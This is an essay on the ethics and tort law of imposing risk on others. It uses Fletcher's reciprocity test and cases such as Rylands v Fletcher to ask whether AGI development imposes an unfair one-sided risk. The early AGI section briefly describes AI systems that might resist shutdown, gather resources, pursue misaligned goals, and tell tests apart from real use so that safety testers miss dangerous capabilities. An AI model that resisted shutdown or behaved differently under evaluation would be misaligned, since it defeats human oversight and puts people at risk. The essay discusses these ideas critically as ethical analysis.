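# Reciprocal and nonreciprocal risk imposition as a test for AGI development

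## Imposing risk on others, and why AGI raises the question

Imposing a risk on someone means raising their chance of being harmed, whether or not the harm happens. Drivers do this to pedestrians, factories do it to people downwind, and anyone who lights a stove does it to the neighbours. Philosophers and lawyers have long disputed which of these acts require the other person's consent, which require compensation, and which people simply have to tolerate. One answer, based on reciprocity, is that people must accept the risks they all impose on each other, but not risks that run only one way. Artificial general intelligence (AGI), an AI system that matches or exceeds people at nearly all intellectual work, is a new case in this dispute because many researchers think building it could kill everyone.

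The mathematician Olle Häggström (2025), in *Advanced AI and the ethics of risking everything*, approaches that case through an analogy. A passenger is in a taxi with two close relatives when the bridge ahead starts to lift for a ship. The driver, annoyed at the delay, asks whether to try jumping the gap. Success would save five minutes, but there is a 1% chance of a crash that kills all four of them. Any sane passenger would decline. Häggström then compares the driver with Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, who in August 2025 was deciding whether to release a new model, GPT-5.

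The two situations differ in three ways, and Häggström thinks each makes Altman's duty of restraint stronger than the driver's. The passengers know the odds, whereas nobody has a reliable estimate of the chance that a new AI model will lead to catastrophe. The stakes are also far larger: five minutes matter little compared with the good that a widely used model might do, and eight billion lives are at stake rather than four. Finally, the driver asks the passengers for permission, but Altman had sought it from few or none of the people whose lives the release might put at risk.

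The point about permission seems the most solid, because it depends on neither the probability of harm nor the size of the stakes. An unknown probability could be well below 1%, so not knowing it favours caution only with a further argument about how to act under uncertainty. Larger stakes include larger benefits, which favour release, even if it is hard to think of a product worth risking everybody's life for.

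OpenAI has since released GPT-5 and stronger models, and no catastrophe followed. That does not settle whether the release was acceptable, any more than a safe landing would vindicate the driver. Häggström gives an older example. Before the first nuclear test, in July 1945, some physicists on the Manhattan Project worried that the explosion might ignite the atmosphere. Three colleagues looked into it, judged ignition very unlikely, and still recommended further work. Physicists now know that the atmosphere could not have caught fire, but the people in charge did not know this when they went ahead with the test.

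### Risk without harm

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Risk* (2007) lists five technical meanings of "risk", including the probability of an unwanted event and that probability multiplied by the event's severity, which gives, for instance, an expected number of deaths. Risk analysts mostly use the product. Neither is easy to apply to AGI, because there is no record of past AGI catastrophes. Steigleder's *Risk and Rights* (2012) uses the word more broadly, to mean a realistic possibility of harm, whether or not anyone can quantify it, and this usage fits AGI better.

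Steigleder describes risk imposition as one person acting while the other is entirely passive, but concedes that this is often too simple, because people contribute to their own exposure by being where they are. A pedestrian who stayed at home would be in no danger from traffic. But pedestrians usually have every right to be on the pavement, so we must still ask whether the driver may act in a way that endangers them.

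People can reasonably object to a risk even if it never turns into harm. *Probability, Normalcy, and the Right against Risk Imposition* (Smith 2024) illustrates this with Russian roulette. A man loads one chamber of a revolver, spins the cylinder, aims at a sleeping neighbour's head and pulls the trigger. The chamber under the hammer is empty and the neighbour never finds out, yet a bystander could rightly have used force to stop the man, and a court could rightly punish him.

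### AGI and the case for catastrophic risk

Shane Legg came up with the term "artificial general intelligence" in 2001 for a book by Ben Goertzel, unaware that another writer had already used it. Researchers still have no agreed way of measuring AGI, according to *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (2026). One proposal, *A Definition of AGI* (2025), defines it as matching the breadth and depth of a well-educated adult's skills. It scores systems on ten equally weighted abilities, so that excelling at a few cannot make up for gaps in the others. For the ethics of risk, the exact threshold probably matters less than whether AI systems become able to escape human control.

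An existential catastrophe is human extinction or an equally permanent loss of humanity's prospects, such as a future in which people survive but never again have a say in what happens to them. In a 2023 survey reported in *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026), AI researchers estimated how likely AI advances were to cause "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". Among 1,321 respondents, the median answer was 5% and the mean was 16.2%, a gap which implies that a minority gave very high figures. These are opinions, and they vary a lot between groups. The self-selected audience at the Harvard event that the paper studied had a median of around 50% before the speakers began.

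Such figures rest on a fairly short argument. Häggström argues that engineers could build a machine far better than any human at the kinds of thinking that matter for seizing power, since thought does not seem to need a biological brain and evolution is unlikely to have produced the highest possible intelligence. Such a machine may arrive soon. Unless its makers manage to give it goals that fit human interests, it may pursue other goals at people's expense. Almost any goal is easier to reach for a system that stays switched on and gathers resources, so a capable system could resist shutdown whatever its purpose. There is also experimental evidence that training can instil the wrong goal. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) describes an AI agent that researchers trained to collect a coin, which always lay in the same place. When they moved the coin, the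 agent ignored it and went to the old spot.

Bengio and colleagues write that people could lose control of AI in a way they could not easily reverse only if AI systems were able to undermine oversight, tended to use that ability, and were deployed in a way that let them do so. Experts disagree about whether this will ever happen. Sceptics argue that the systems will never be capable enough, or that monitoring will catch dangerous behaviour in time.

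AI systems are changing quickly, which matters for both arguments. In February 2026, Bengio and colleagues wrote that AI agents still failed at longer tasks, but that the length of time they could work on their own had doubled about every seven months since 2019. They also reported that it had become more common for models to distinguish tests from real use, so safety testers could miss a dangerous capability before release. When evaluators gave OpenAI's o3 model a set of tasks that made no sense, it wrote in its reasoning that the tasks might be a test. This evidence doesn't show that an AI system will act against people, but it makes it harder to be confident that AI could not do so, or that someone would notice.

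A handful of companies are doing most of this work. Häggström names OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and xAI, and says the leading developers are in the United States. Chinese firms such as DeepSeek compete with them.

### The problem of paralysis

The obvious complaint against these companies, that nobody agreed to the danger, relies on a principle that would rule out too much if applied generally. If people have a right not to be killed, they would seem to have a right that others not create a chance of killing them. But Smith points out that using a toaster carries some chance, perhaps one in billions, of starting a fire that kills a neighbour. Nobody thinks the neighbour may forbid people to use toasters for that reason. A right against all risk would let the neighbour do so, and also forbid driving, heating and most other things people do. Philosophers call this the problem of paralysis.

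Holm (2016), in *A Right against Risk-Imposition and the Problem of Paralysis*, examines two ways to keep such a right. One is to limit it to risks above a certain threshold. Smith challenges this with a version of Russian roulette. Suppose the threshold is one in 500,000, and a man chooses at random from 100,000 six-chamber revolvers, only one of which has a bullet in it. The chance of a shot is one in 600,000, which is below the threshold, but what he does is still outrageous.

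Thresholds also go wrong when a risk is spread over many people. Smith uses the philosopher David McCarthy's example of someone who has to get rid of a toxic chemical. Dumping it in a pond gives one neighbour a one-in-a-thousand chance of harm, while dumping it in a river gives each of a million people downstream a one-in-a-million chance. If the threshold lies between those two figures, only dumping it in the pond violates anyone's rights. Yet if the million risks are independent, the chance that dumping it in the river harms at least one person is 1 − (0.999999)^1,000,000, or about 63%. An AI catastrophe would differ from the river case because the deaths would happen together. A one-in-a-million chance of killing everyone at once still looks negligible to each individual, whose own risk is only one in a million.

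The other solution, which McCarthy defends, is that every risk, however small, infringes a right, but good enough reasons can justify the infringement. But people's reasons for making toast are not very good, and Smith replies that a right cannot be worth much if wanting toast is enough to override it.

Another approach is to drop rights altogether and add up the consequences. Under what can be called the reasonableness test, a risk is acceptable if its total benefits exceed its total costs. This ends the paralysis, but it ignores who bears the costs. Sven Ove Hansson (2004) illustrates the problem in *Philosophical Perspectives on Risk* with a gas leak in a chemical factory. The manager can send in the only competent repairman, who will have a 90% chance of dying, or vent the gas, which gives each of 10,000 people nearby a 0.1% chance of dying. Sending in the repairman has the lower expected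 toll, at 0.9 deaths rather than 10. That may be the right decision, but a manager who refused to put nearly all the danger on one person would not be irrational, and the totals leave that consideration out.

### Why individual consent does not scale

Medicine has a working alternative to adding up risks and benefits, which is informed consent. A doctor explains what an operation involves and the patient can refuse it. Häggström, drawing on Hansson, concludes that this practice cannot extend to engineering projects that affect large numbers of third parties. If every affected person has a veto, one refusal is enough to stop the project, and among eight billion people someone will always refuse. If people have no veto, some will have to live with the project against their will. Hansson would not call that informed consent, since it "leaves individuals without the right to opt out".

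The veto also extends to everyday activities. In Hansson's example, one resident of a town could stop another from driving there, and the second could stop the first from heating a house with coal, because the smoke is bad for everyone's health. These vetoes would protect residents from risks imposed by others, but would also prevent them from going about their own lives.

Even if AGI causes no catastrophe, it is likely to upend work and much of the rest of society, and Häggström thinks companies should not be free to impose that change without the public's collective approval. The public would give that approval in elections where AI risk is a central issue and voters understand it. He saw nothing like this happening in 2025. Later that year, tens of thousands of people signed a statement along similar lines. They wanted a ban on developing superintelligence, meaning AI substantially smarter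 than humans at all cognitive tasks, until scientists broadly agree that it can be done safely and there is "strong public buy-in". *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) takes this statement as its starting point.

A majority vote prevents any one person from vetoing a risk, but the people who lose the vote have not consented, and people in other countries cannot vote. So even a democratic majority needs some principle for deciding which risks it may fairly impose on people who have not consented.

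### Reciprocity as a substitute

Hansson considers a rule that nobody should face a risk unless it brings that same person a greater benefit. The rule would end traffic, because a resident of Stockholm gains nothing from a stranger's trip across the city. But the resident may drive too, so each puts the other in roughly the same danger and gets the same freedom in return, and Hansson supposes that both come out ahead. This arrangement doesn't require every pedestrian's consent. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy presents such exchanges as part of the answer to when people may expose each other to risk, which leaves room for other conditions, such as a fair division of the benefits.

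Courts face a practical form of the same question in tort, the branch of law that lets injured people claim compensation from those legally responsible. Under negligence, the person who caused the harm pays only if they failed to take reasonable care, while under strict liability they pay even if they took it. In 1972 the legal scholar George Fletcher proposed that whether victims can claim depends on reciprocity.

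It is not obvious whether such a test would count the risk from AGI as one of the ordinary risks that everyone imposes on everyone, or as a one-sided risk that a few people impose on the rest. The developers would die in an extinction along with everyone else, just as the taxi driver would die in the crash. But sharing a danger is different from creating it for one another, and the passengers have done nothing to endanger the driver. Similarly, most people have done nothing to the staff of OpenAI that compares with a risk of extinction, though they do buy AI products and expose each other to plenty of other dangers every day.

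## The reciprocity test in tort theory

Around 1970, scholars in Chicago and New Haven were arguing that courts should decide accident cases efficiently, so that total benefits exceed total costs. In *Fairness and Utility in Tort Theory*, Fletcher (1972) objected that this neglected the two people in court. He argued that a judge should consider the risks each was imposing on the other and ignore how useful their activities were to the rest of society.

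Under Fletcher's rule, a victim has a right to compensation for harm from a risk that is "greater in degree and different in order" than any the victim was imposing on the defendant. Fletcher calls such a risk nonreciprocal. If the two people expose each other to roughly the same degree of risk, the risk is reciprocal, and whoever gets hurt has no claim. "Different in order" means something like a different kind of danger. This phrase seems to add little to the test, though, because Fletcher also treats negligent driving as nonreciprocal, and it poses a greater danger than ordinary driving but of the same kind.

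For Fletcher, the victim of a nonreciprocal risk deserves compensation, but the defendant does not always have to provide it, since he excuses people who acted under compulsion or could not have known about the danger. The victim must also have suffered an injury. In Smith's Russian roulette example, the risk to the sleeping neighbour was clearly nonreciprocal, but the neighbour would have no claim because the chamber was empty.

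### The right to equal security

The rule rests on a principle that Fletcher adapted from the philosopher John Rawls. Rawls held that each person should have as much liberty as is compatible with the same liberty for everyone else. Fletcher replaces liberty with security, so everyone has a right to as much security from harm as is compatible with the same security for everyone else. People must accept background risk, the level of danger that comes with living together, but anyone harmed by a risk beyond that level can claim damages from whoever created it.

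Fletcher argues that drivers should have to accept the danger from other drivers because they have waived some of their own security by taking up a risky activity. This is a strange waiver, since no driver explicitly agrees to it and many people have to drive to get to work. His other argument seems stronger. If two people endanger each other equally, he writes, strict liability "does no more than substitute one form of risk for another". Suppose two mill owners each have a reservoir with a 1% yearly chance of flooding the other's mill, which would cost $100,000 to repair. Strict liability makes neither owner better off, because each expects to lose $1,000 a year either way, whether to flooding or in damages owed to the other.

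This holds only if liability leaves their behaviour unchanged. Shavell (2018), in *The Mistaken Restriction of Strict Liability to Uncommon Activities*, argues that strict liability makes people more careful than negligence does. An owner who must pay for every flood has a reason to store less water and to take precautions that a court would never notice. Under negligence, an owner who takes the care that courts can check pays nothing for the floods that still happen. If strict liability halved both risks, both mill owners would gain, even though their risks remained reciprocal. Fletcher could reply that he is asking what the owners owe each other, not how to prevent floods. But he would then need some other reason for leaving the loss with whoever suffers it.

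### Reservoirs and docks

Fletcher developed his rule from two seemingly dissimilar cases. In the House of Lords' *Rylands v Fletcher* (1868), mill owners had hired an engineer and a contractor to build a reservoir near a coal mine. (The mine's operator, Thomas Fletcher, shared the theorist's surname.) The builders dealt carelessly with disused shafts under the site, and when the reservoir filled, water broke through the shafts and flooded the mine. The owners had not been careless themselves and were not liable for their independent contractors' negligence, but the Lords still made them pay. Lord Cairns called the reservoir a "non-natural use" of the land, which the owners had undertaken at their own peril. He also approved Justice Blackburn's rule, from the court below, that anyone who collects on their land something likely to do mischief if it escapes must keep it in or answer for the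 damage.

Neither explanation satisfied Fletcher. Water in a pipe and fire in a fireplace can also do mischief if they escape, and Blackburn can hardly have wanted strict liability for those. Cairns came closer, because the reservoir did not fit how people in the area used their land, and it exposed miners to a danger that was not part of their way of life. Fletcher then imagined the same reservoir in textile country, among many other mills, dams and reservoirs. Each owner there would have threatened the others with flooding, and strict liability would have made little sense.

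A case like this variant reached the Texas Supreme Court in *Turner v. Big Lake Oil Co* (1936). Salt water had escaped from ponds that oil producers used in running their wells, damaging a ranch's grass and polluting the water holes where its livestock drank. A jury found no negligence, and the court refused to hold the producers liable without it. One of the court's four reasons was the climate. Unlike rainy England, West Texas is so dry that ranchers keep water in thousands of ponds and tanks, so the judges considered water storage a natural and necessary use of land there. They said much the same about storing salt water in oil country.

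This looks like the verdict Fletcher would predict, but the judges reached it by asking whether storing water was normal in the region. The reciprocity test would have required them to ask whether these ranchers endangered the oil producers. The two risks were probably not close to equal, because a burst cattle pond would likely do much less harm to an oil well than brine does to a pasture.

The other case was about a steamship, the Reynolds, which was unloading in Duluth in November 1905 when a violent storm hit. No tug would come out, and leaving the dock would have been foolhardy, so the crew kept the ship tied up and replaced the lines as they wore through. For more than a day the waves threw the ship against the dock, doing $500 of damage to it. In *Vincent v. Lake Erie Transp. Co* (1910), the Supreme Court of Minnesota accepted that the crew had acted prudently but still made the shipowner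 pay, because the crew had deliberately saved the ship at the dock's expense. The majority reasoned that a starving man may take food without guilt but should pay for it when he can.

Fletcher argues that the shipowner owed the money because the ship endangered the dock but not vice versa. If two sailors had tied their ships to a single buoy and the ships had scraped against each other, he thinks neither should have paid. He concedes that *Vincent* isn't a perfect example, because the two sides had a commercial relationship and could have bargained over storm damage. Justice Lewis argued similarly in dissent that anyone who builds a dock and contracts with ships takes the risk of a storm.

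A further difficulty is that the Supreme Court of Minnesota said the dock's owners would have recovered nothing if the storm had disabled the ship and thrown it against the dock. The danger would have been just as one-sided, but the judges based liability on the crew's decision to hold the ship where it was. Fletcher could perhaps reach the same result by treating the storm as an excuse, but the result would then depend on the excuse rather than on reciprocity.

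### Planes, animals and drivers

Fletcher's clearest contrast comes from aviation. A pilot endangers the people under the flight path, but they don't endanger the pilot, so the pilot or the plane's owner should pay for damage on the ground even if nobody was careless. Two planes flying in the same area endanger each other, so a claim after a mid-air collision should succeed only if somebody flew or maintained a plane negligently.

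Shortly before Fletcher wrote, the American Law Institute, whose Restatements summarise US law for judges, reversed its position of a year earlier and voted for strict liability for all ground damage from aircraft. Courts did not consistently follow this rule, and Shavell reports that negligence is now the norm in American suits over ground damage. This weakens Fletcher's claim that the courts were already applying the reciprocity test, though it is not an objection to the test as an account of fairness.

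The keeper of a coyote is strictly liable if it bites someone, however carefully the keeper locked the cage, but the owner of an ordinary dog is not. Fletcher argues that this is because most households have pets, children or friends who pose some small danger to the neighbours, and these different dangers offset one another. Bringing an unruly horse into the city exceeds that shared level of risk.

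Fletcher extends the theory to negligence with the example of driving. Ordinary drivers endanger each other about equally, so when no one is at fault in an accident, the victim must bear the loss. A driver who speeds or ignores a red light creates more danger than other drivers create in return, and must pay for the harm. If the victim was driving just as badly, the risks are even again, which is how Fletcher explains the traditional rule that a negligent victim could not recover. So negligence and strict liability apply the same principle with different baselines. The baseline is the mostly minor danger of ordinary life for strict liability and the danger of normal driving for negligence on the road.

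### Communities of risk

A community of risk is the group within which risks are compared, and Fletcher says it can vary in size. Keeping a pet is reciprocal among all residents, and driving is reciprocal among people who drive normally. He adds that even negligent driving might be reciprocal among negligent drivers. Within any such community, the person who causes damage should not have to pay for it.

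The choice of community can change whether a victim should be compensated. Suppose a careful driver hits a pedestrian. If the community is everyone in traffic at that moment, the risk is nonreciprocal because pedestrians pose little danger to people in cars, so the pedestrian should receive compensation. But if it is everyone in a town where nearly all adults drive, the pedestrian probably imposes the same risk on others on other days, and should receive nothing.

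Fletcher describes motoring as a nonreciprocal risk to pedestrians, but in a footnote he imagines a motorist who runs down a pedestrian walking to their own parked car. He leaves open whether the risks that the two impose as drivers must exist at the same time to offset each other. He also imagines an ambulance that hits one pedestrian while rushing to save another. The victim has done nothing dangerous but belongs to a class of people whom ambulances rescue, and it is unclear whether that should count. Fletcher says only that these problems "require further thought". Legal systems also differ on when drivers must compensate pedestrians. Shavell notes that American drivers have to pay only when negligent, while drivers in France and Germany usually have to pay even if they were careful.

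American law uses a cruder test than Fletcher's. Under the current Restatement, an activity is abnormally dangerous, and so subject to strict liability, if it is not in common use and remains highly risky even when everyone takes reasonable care. Blasting is the standard example. Fletcher thought his theory explained why an earlier Restatement had singled out uncommon activities, because an activity that few people engage in probably endangers many who don't. But Shavell points out that courts can interpret "common" very broadly. A single gas company may count as carrying on a common activity because its pipes run throughout a town. Under Fletcher's test, the company should be strictly liable if a pipe explodes, because the residents do nothing that endangers it to a comparable degree.

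Shavell would drop the requirement that the activity be uncommon. He argues that if one blasting firm should pay for the harm it causes despite taking care, it should still pay when many other firms are blasting, because their presence doesn't affect its own precautions. He also rejects Fletcher's view that strict liability should apply only to one-sided risks. But the blasting argument weakens the American rule more than it weakens reciprocity, because under Fletcher's test the presence of other blasting firms matters only if the victim owns one of them.

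The theory's greater weakness is that it does not fix the size of the community. A court can make almost any risk reciprocal by defining the community narrowly enough, for example by comparing crop dusters only with other crop dusters. Fletcher wonders whether crop dusting is reciprocal only if everyone does it or whether half the residents is enough, and concedes that such questions call for judgment and metaphor. Later critics, including Heidi Hurd and Adam Slavny, have questioned both how to match risks and why matching them should matter.

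### The reasonableness test

The rival reasonableness test avoids these comparisons. A court adds up the costs and benefits of the risk for everyone, and the victim recovers only if the costs are greater. Fletcher argues that this approach took over in American courts from the mid-nineteenth century. One of his examples is a streetcar that occasionally jumps the tracks. Better rails would mean much higher fares, so a court might find it reasonable to let some accidents happen. He asks why the passengers should benefit at the expense of injured bystanders.

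The best-known version of the test comes from Judge Learned Hand, in the Second Circuit's *United States v. Carroll Towing Co* (1947). In January 1944, the barge Anna C was lying in New York harbour with a cargo of flour. Its attendant had been away for 21 hours without a good excuse. A tug's crew and a harbourmaster adjusted the barge's mooring lines while moving other vessels. The lines failed, and the barge drifted into a tanker, whose propeller punched a hole in it. Nearby tugs had pumps and could have kept the barge afloat, but nobody was on board to notice the leak, and it sank.

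The question for Hand was whether the barge's owner had been negligent in leaving it unattended. He named three variables: the probability P that a vessel breaks loose, the size L of the resulting loss, and the burden B of adequate precautions. Someone who fails to take a precaution is negligent if

B < P × L.

Hand put no figures into the formula. He held that, in a busy wartime harbour, it was fair to expect an attendant on board during daylight working hours. The owner therefore had to bear a third of the damage from the sinking.

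The two tests can disagree. Suppose a company builds a reservoir above a farm. Each year there is a 1 in 1,000 chance that the dam will burst and do $5 million of damage, so P × L is $5,000. Reinforcing the dam would remove the danger but cost $20,000 a year, which is more than P × L, so the company isn't negligent if it leaves the dam as it is. The reservoir also earns $100,000 a year, so its benefits easily exceed its costs. If the dam bursts, the farmer bears the whole $5 million under the reasonableness test. Under the reciprocity test the company pays, because the farm doesn't expose the company to any similar risk.

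In this example the choice of test affects who bears the loss but not safety. A company that had to pay for a burst dam would still build the reservoir, and would still not spend $20,000 a year to avoid an expected bill of $5,000.

Someone who cares about total welfare can still side against the company. Shavell, an economist of law, judges liability rules mainly by how well they reduce accidents, and he favours strict liability for dangerous activities. Courts often cannot tell whether a company trained its staff properly or should have replaced an old crane, but a company that pays for all the harm it causes has to consider these things anyway. Fletcher and Shavell could both make the reservoir's owner pay, Fletcher because the farmer has a right to equal security and Shavell because liability would make dams safer.

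American law has moved towards Fletcher on the relevance of an activity's usefulness. According to *Robust Rationales, Slender Doctrines* (2009), the 1977 Restatement made an activity's value to the community a factor in whether it was abnormally dangerous. In a 2005 draft of its successor, that value is "not a direct factor".

Fletcher (1986), in *This Week's Citation Classic*, described the dispute as one between followers of Kant, who start from the rights of the two parties, and utilitarians, who start from the consequences for society. He did not expect either side to win. In *Remembering Gary—and Tort Theory* (2002), he wrote that he had implicitly favoured reciprocity but had never believed that a synthesis could resolve the conflict. Many readers had taken his article as a complete theory of tort law, which was more than he had intended.

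### Nonreciprocal compared with other complaints

People often object that a risk is unreasonable, that nobody consented to it, that it falls unequally, or that nobody will pay for the harm. A nonreciprocal risk may have all of these faults or none of them.

The reservoir above the farm imposes a nonreciprocal risk, but a reasonable one, at least by the sums above. A risk can also be reciprocal and unreasonable, as when two people race each other on a public road. If they collide, neither has a claim against the other under Fletcher's rule, although a pedestrian they hit would.

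Risks can be reciprocal without consent, as when drivers endanger one another without asking permission. People can also consent to nonreciprocal risks. A patient who agrees to an operation, for example, accepts a danger that they do not impose on the surgeon. Fletcher mostly sets such agreements aside, because people who deal with each other by agreement can settle who bears which risk.

Equal exposure is probably the easiest thing to mistake for reciprocity. For example, a pilot might live under the flight path of their own plane. When a colleague flies it, the pilot's family is in as much danger as the family next door. But the neighbours do nothing to endanger the pilot, so the risk that the pilot imposes on them is nonreciprocal.

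Compensating someone afterward doesn't change whether the risk was reciprocal. The dock owners in Duluth received $500, but the ship had still imposed a one-sided risk on them. Two careful pilots whose planes collide receive nothing from each other, and Fletcher sees no unfairness in that.

A risk can therefore be nonreciprocal without being wrong. Fletcher later criticised two leading tort theorists, Ernest Weinrib and Jules Coleman, for assuming that only wrongdoers can owe damages. He argued that this assumption left them unable to explain *Vincent* or *Rylands*, where the defendants had to pay even though their conduct was reasonable and socially useful.

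### Compensation rather than prohibition

Showing that a risk is nonreciprocal does not show that anyone may stop it. Fletcher says that a violation of equal security does not by itself entitle the victim to an injunction (a court order to stop), nor does it justify criminal penalties. Society may often need some people to bear more danger than others. It owes them payment if the danger turns into harm, so the law ends up "taxing, but not prohibiting, socially useful activities".

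He mentions a 1970 case in which New York's highest court held a cement company liable for air pollution. The judges treated damages as a question of the parties' rights, but they considered the economic effects of closing the plant when deciding whether to also order the pollution to stop.

Sometimes the damages would be so large that paying them would end the activity, which in practice is the same as banning it. Fletcher thinks the victims should still receive their money. If society wants the activity to continue, it can subsidise the company or set up a public compensation scheme. Either way, taxpayers rather than the injured bear the cost of keeping a useful but dangerous business going.

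An outright ban therefore needs a separate argument. Fletcher finds bans questionable when the activity is reasonable, which suggests that the usual argument for a ban would be that the risk's total harm outweighs its benefits. The reciprocity test was meant to avoid that calculation.

Allowing the activity and compensating its victims is fair only if money can make up for the harm. Fletcher calls compensation a "surrogate" for the security that a victim has lost. It is a good surrogate when a mine is flooded or a dock is battered, because the owner can repair the damage and carry on. Shavell notes that money often cannot make up for a serious injury, and presumably never for death. Relatives can collect damages after an ordinary fatal accident, but if an activity killed everyone, nobody would be left to pay damages or claim them.

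## When two risks offset each other, and why it should matter

Fletcher's reciprocity test treats people's risks like debts, which cancel out if they are about the same size. The legal philosopher Heidi Hurd doubts that risks can work this way. In *Nonreciprocal Risk Imposition, Unjust Enrichment, and the Foundations of Tort Law* (2003), she argues that Fletcher's thesis fits the law badly, is morally unattractive and ultimately makes no sense.

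### Which risks are alike

Hurd imagines two neighbours. One keeps an ocelot, a medium-sized wildcat, and the other hangs heavy safes over the pavement. Ocelots tend to pounce from high places, so both neighbours create "risks from above", but so do people who fly planes, keep pigeons or play golf. A judge could just as well group the ocelot's bite with dog bites, animal bites or wounds from anything sharp. Any two things are alike and different in endless ways, so Hurd sees no principled way to choose the category. If judges used whichever categories have statistics behind them, the verdict would depend on what data somebody happened to collect.

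Fletcher had seen this problem. He thought a dog and a neighbour's cat presumably offset each other, but was less sure how to compare a motorist with a cyclist, or someone playing street baseball with a neighbour who goes out shooting quail. He conceded that someone could plausibly put all sports that send objects through the air in one class, whether baseballs, arrows or bullets. Hurd replies that this class would include both a contract killer with a machine gun and a child with a frisbee, but leave out people who store dangerous chemicals.

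This is a good objection to sorting risks by activity, but it is much weaker if the court compares how likely each person is to harm the other, and how badly. The abstract of Fletcher's article describes roughly this test, which considers only the degree of risk each party imposes on the other and possible excuses. Suppose the ocelot has a 1 in 10,000 chance each year of seriously injuring the neighbour, and the safe has a 1 in 1,000 chance of killing the ocelot's owner. The safe is the greater risk, and it makes no difference that both dangers come from above. Similarly, a collision between a car and a bicycle is far more likely to kill the cyclist than the driver, so the driver's risk is nonreciprocal even though both are using the road.

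Some sorting is still necessary, because harms differ in severity. Risks of death should be compared with other risks of death, and no number of broken windows should offset them. Suppose one family's footballs break $200 worth of their neighbour's windows every month, or $2,400 a year, and the neighbour's dam has a 1 in 5,000 chance each year of drowning someone in the family. If a court values a life at $10 million and compares the risks in dollars, the dam's expected cost is $2,000 a year, and the court will wrongly conclude that the family imposes the greater risk. Avoiding this mistake means sorting risks by kind of harm, but kinds of harm are fewer and easier to tell apart than kinds of activity.

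Hurd also points out that a court would have to compare all the risks that two neighbours impose on each other. A pit bull's owner seems to impose the greater risk on a neighbour whose only pets are goldfish, but the neighbour's tractor could roll, the pond could flood, and a child might throw the neighbour's boomerang. Nobody could add up all the risks between every pair of neighbours, but a court needs a full count only when the totals are close. It can decide that a blasting company endangers the house next door more than the household endangers the company without counting every minor risk.

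### Whose estimate counts

Likelihoods are also hard to compare because they depend on what someone knows. Hurd argues that if the laws of physics determine everything, at least at the scale of everyday objects, then every event has an objective probability of either one or zero. On this view, a bullet that misses someone's head by an inch was never going to hit it. Calling the shot risky describes our ignorance, and the plaintiff and defendant may be ignorant of different things. Hurd asks why a defendant should answer for an estimate that neither party made and that an all-knowing observer would reject.

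Accident statistics do not remove the difficulty, as the legal scholar Kenneth Simons explains in a 2018 Jotwell review of John Oberdiek's book *Imposing Risk*. A man's chance of dying in a car crash may be quite different depending on whether we classify him as an American man, an actor born in Indiana, or a regular smoker, though these descriptions could all be true of him. Philosophers call this the reference class problem.

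Oberdiek estimates risk from the evidence that a reasonable person would have had, meaning what the person would have known after taking reasonable care to find out. If the estimate used what the person actually believed, someone who ignored obvious warnings could claim to have imposed little risk. Using the full facts would be too strict, because nobody can act on facts that they have no way of discovering. Oberdiek's approach seems a good answer to Hurd, since the defendant could and should have made the estimate. A court can use the same evidence for both sides of the comparison.

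Hurd's own argument also counts against her. She notes that we punish reckless driving without waiting for a crash, because we are confident that it is dangerous. If ordinary evidence can justify that confidence, it should also be able to show that one person imposes a much larger risk than another.

It will not settle every case, however. Oberdiek says people must describe the risks they impose in the gravest way, so that they can justify them to potential victims. For example, we should consider the danger to coal miners in West Virginia, not the lower danger to everyone living in coal country. Simons asks whether we should then use the even higher risk to miners who are inattentive or already ill, and finds no answer in the book. Anyone who calls a risk nonreciprocal should therefore state the evidence and description they are using, so that others can check whether a different description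 would reverse the result.

Judging risk by the defendant's evidence also makes Fletcher's excuse of unavoidable ignorance unnecessary, because on Oberdiek's account, people who could not have known about a danger imposed no significant risk.

### Risks that never turn into harm

Suppose someone walks under one of the suspended safes. It doesn't fall, and the person never learns it was there. Hurd sees no way that person's life has gone worse. Whoever hung the safe may be culpable, and the criminal law may punish them, but in her view they have wronged nobody. The same would apply to the man who plays Russian roulette with a sleeping neighbour.

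If Hurd is right, Fletcher has a problem, because he bases compensation on a right to equal security, which people lose as soon as the risk begins. Hurd interprets this as a theory of unjust enrichment, under which people must give up what they unfairly gained at someone else's expense. The ocelot's keeper starts to gain when the animal comes home and stops when it escapes and mauls a child. If the unfair gain is the reason for payment, the keeper should pay the neighbours throughout that time, whether or not the ocelot ever hurts anyone. Hurd concludes that people "should be taxed for risks, not sued for harms", which is not how tort law works. She also wonders why Fletcher allows any excuses, since someone who innocently takes the wrong umbrella still has to return it.

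Financially, the tax and the lawsuit may not differ much. The reservoir above the farm has an expected damage of $5,000 a year. Under a tax, the owner would pay the farmer that sum every year, enough to buy full flood insurance if the insurer charged only the expected loss. Under strict liability, the owner would pay nothing in most years and $5 million if the dam burst. The owner's expected cost is the same, but the tax requires someone to price every risk, while the courts only have to deal with the few that end in harm. Hurd rejects a similar defence because people can often recognise a risk before anyone gets hurt. That is true, but pricing a risk is much harder than recognising it.

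The tort theorist Gregory Keating has a more principled explanation of why people owe payment only after harm occurs. According to Cappelletti's *Justifying Harm-Based Strict Liability*, Keating thinks the wrong lies in harming someone without repairing the harm. People may impose certain risks as long as they make good any damage. In *Reasonableness and Risk*, a reply to critics of his book of the same name, Keating (2025) argues that strict liability therefore doesn't reduce to a system of prices. One of those critics, Papayannis (2025), objects in *Tort Law without Interpersonal Justice* that Keating gives people no duty to avoid causing harm, only a duty to pay for it. Having only a duty to pay seems more troubling when people die than when fields flood.

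Hurd notes that Jules Coleman once held a view like the one she attributes to Fletcher. Coleman's "annulment theory", which he later abandoned, required people to give up wrongful gains, even those they made without harming anyone.

Oberdiek, by contrast, argues that imposing a risk can wrong someone even if they never find out and no harm results. He compares it to setting a trap on a path. The trap takes away the option of stepping there safely, even if nobody ever steps there. Similarly, a drunk driver leaves other people with fewer safe choices. A motorist in the next lane may notice nothing, even though a slight turn of the wheel could have killed them.

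Simons finds Oberdiek's account attractive in some cases but doubts that lost options explain why imposing a risk is wrong. Suppose a surgeon accidentally leaves a sponge inside a patient, and it could cause fatal bleeding at any time. The danger is the same whatever the patient does, so the sponge makes none of the patient's choices less safe, yet the patient clearly has a complaint. Simons also imagines an attacker threatening someone who is sitting in a chair. If the attacker fires a gun that will kill the sitter only if they stay still, the sitter loses one safe option. If the attacker instead sets up a device that will kill the sitter if they move at all, the sitter loses every option but one. Oberdiek's account seems to imply that the device is much worse, but someone who plans to stay in the chair has far more reason to fear the gun.

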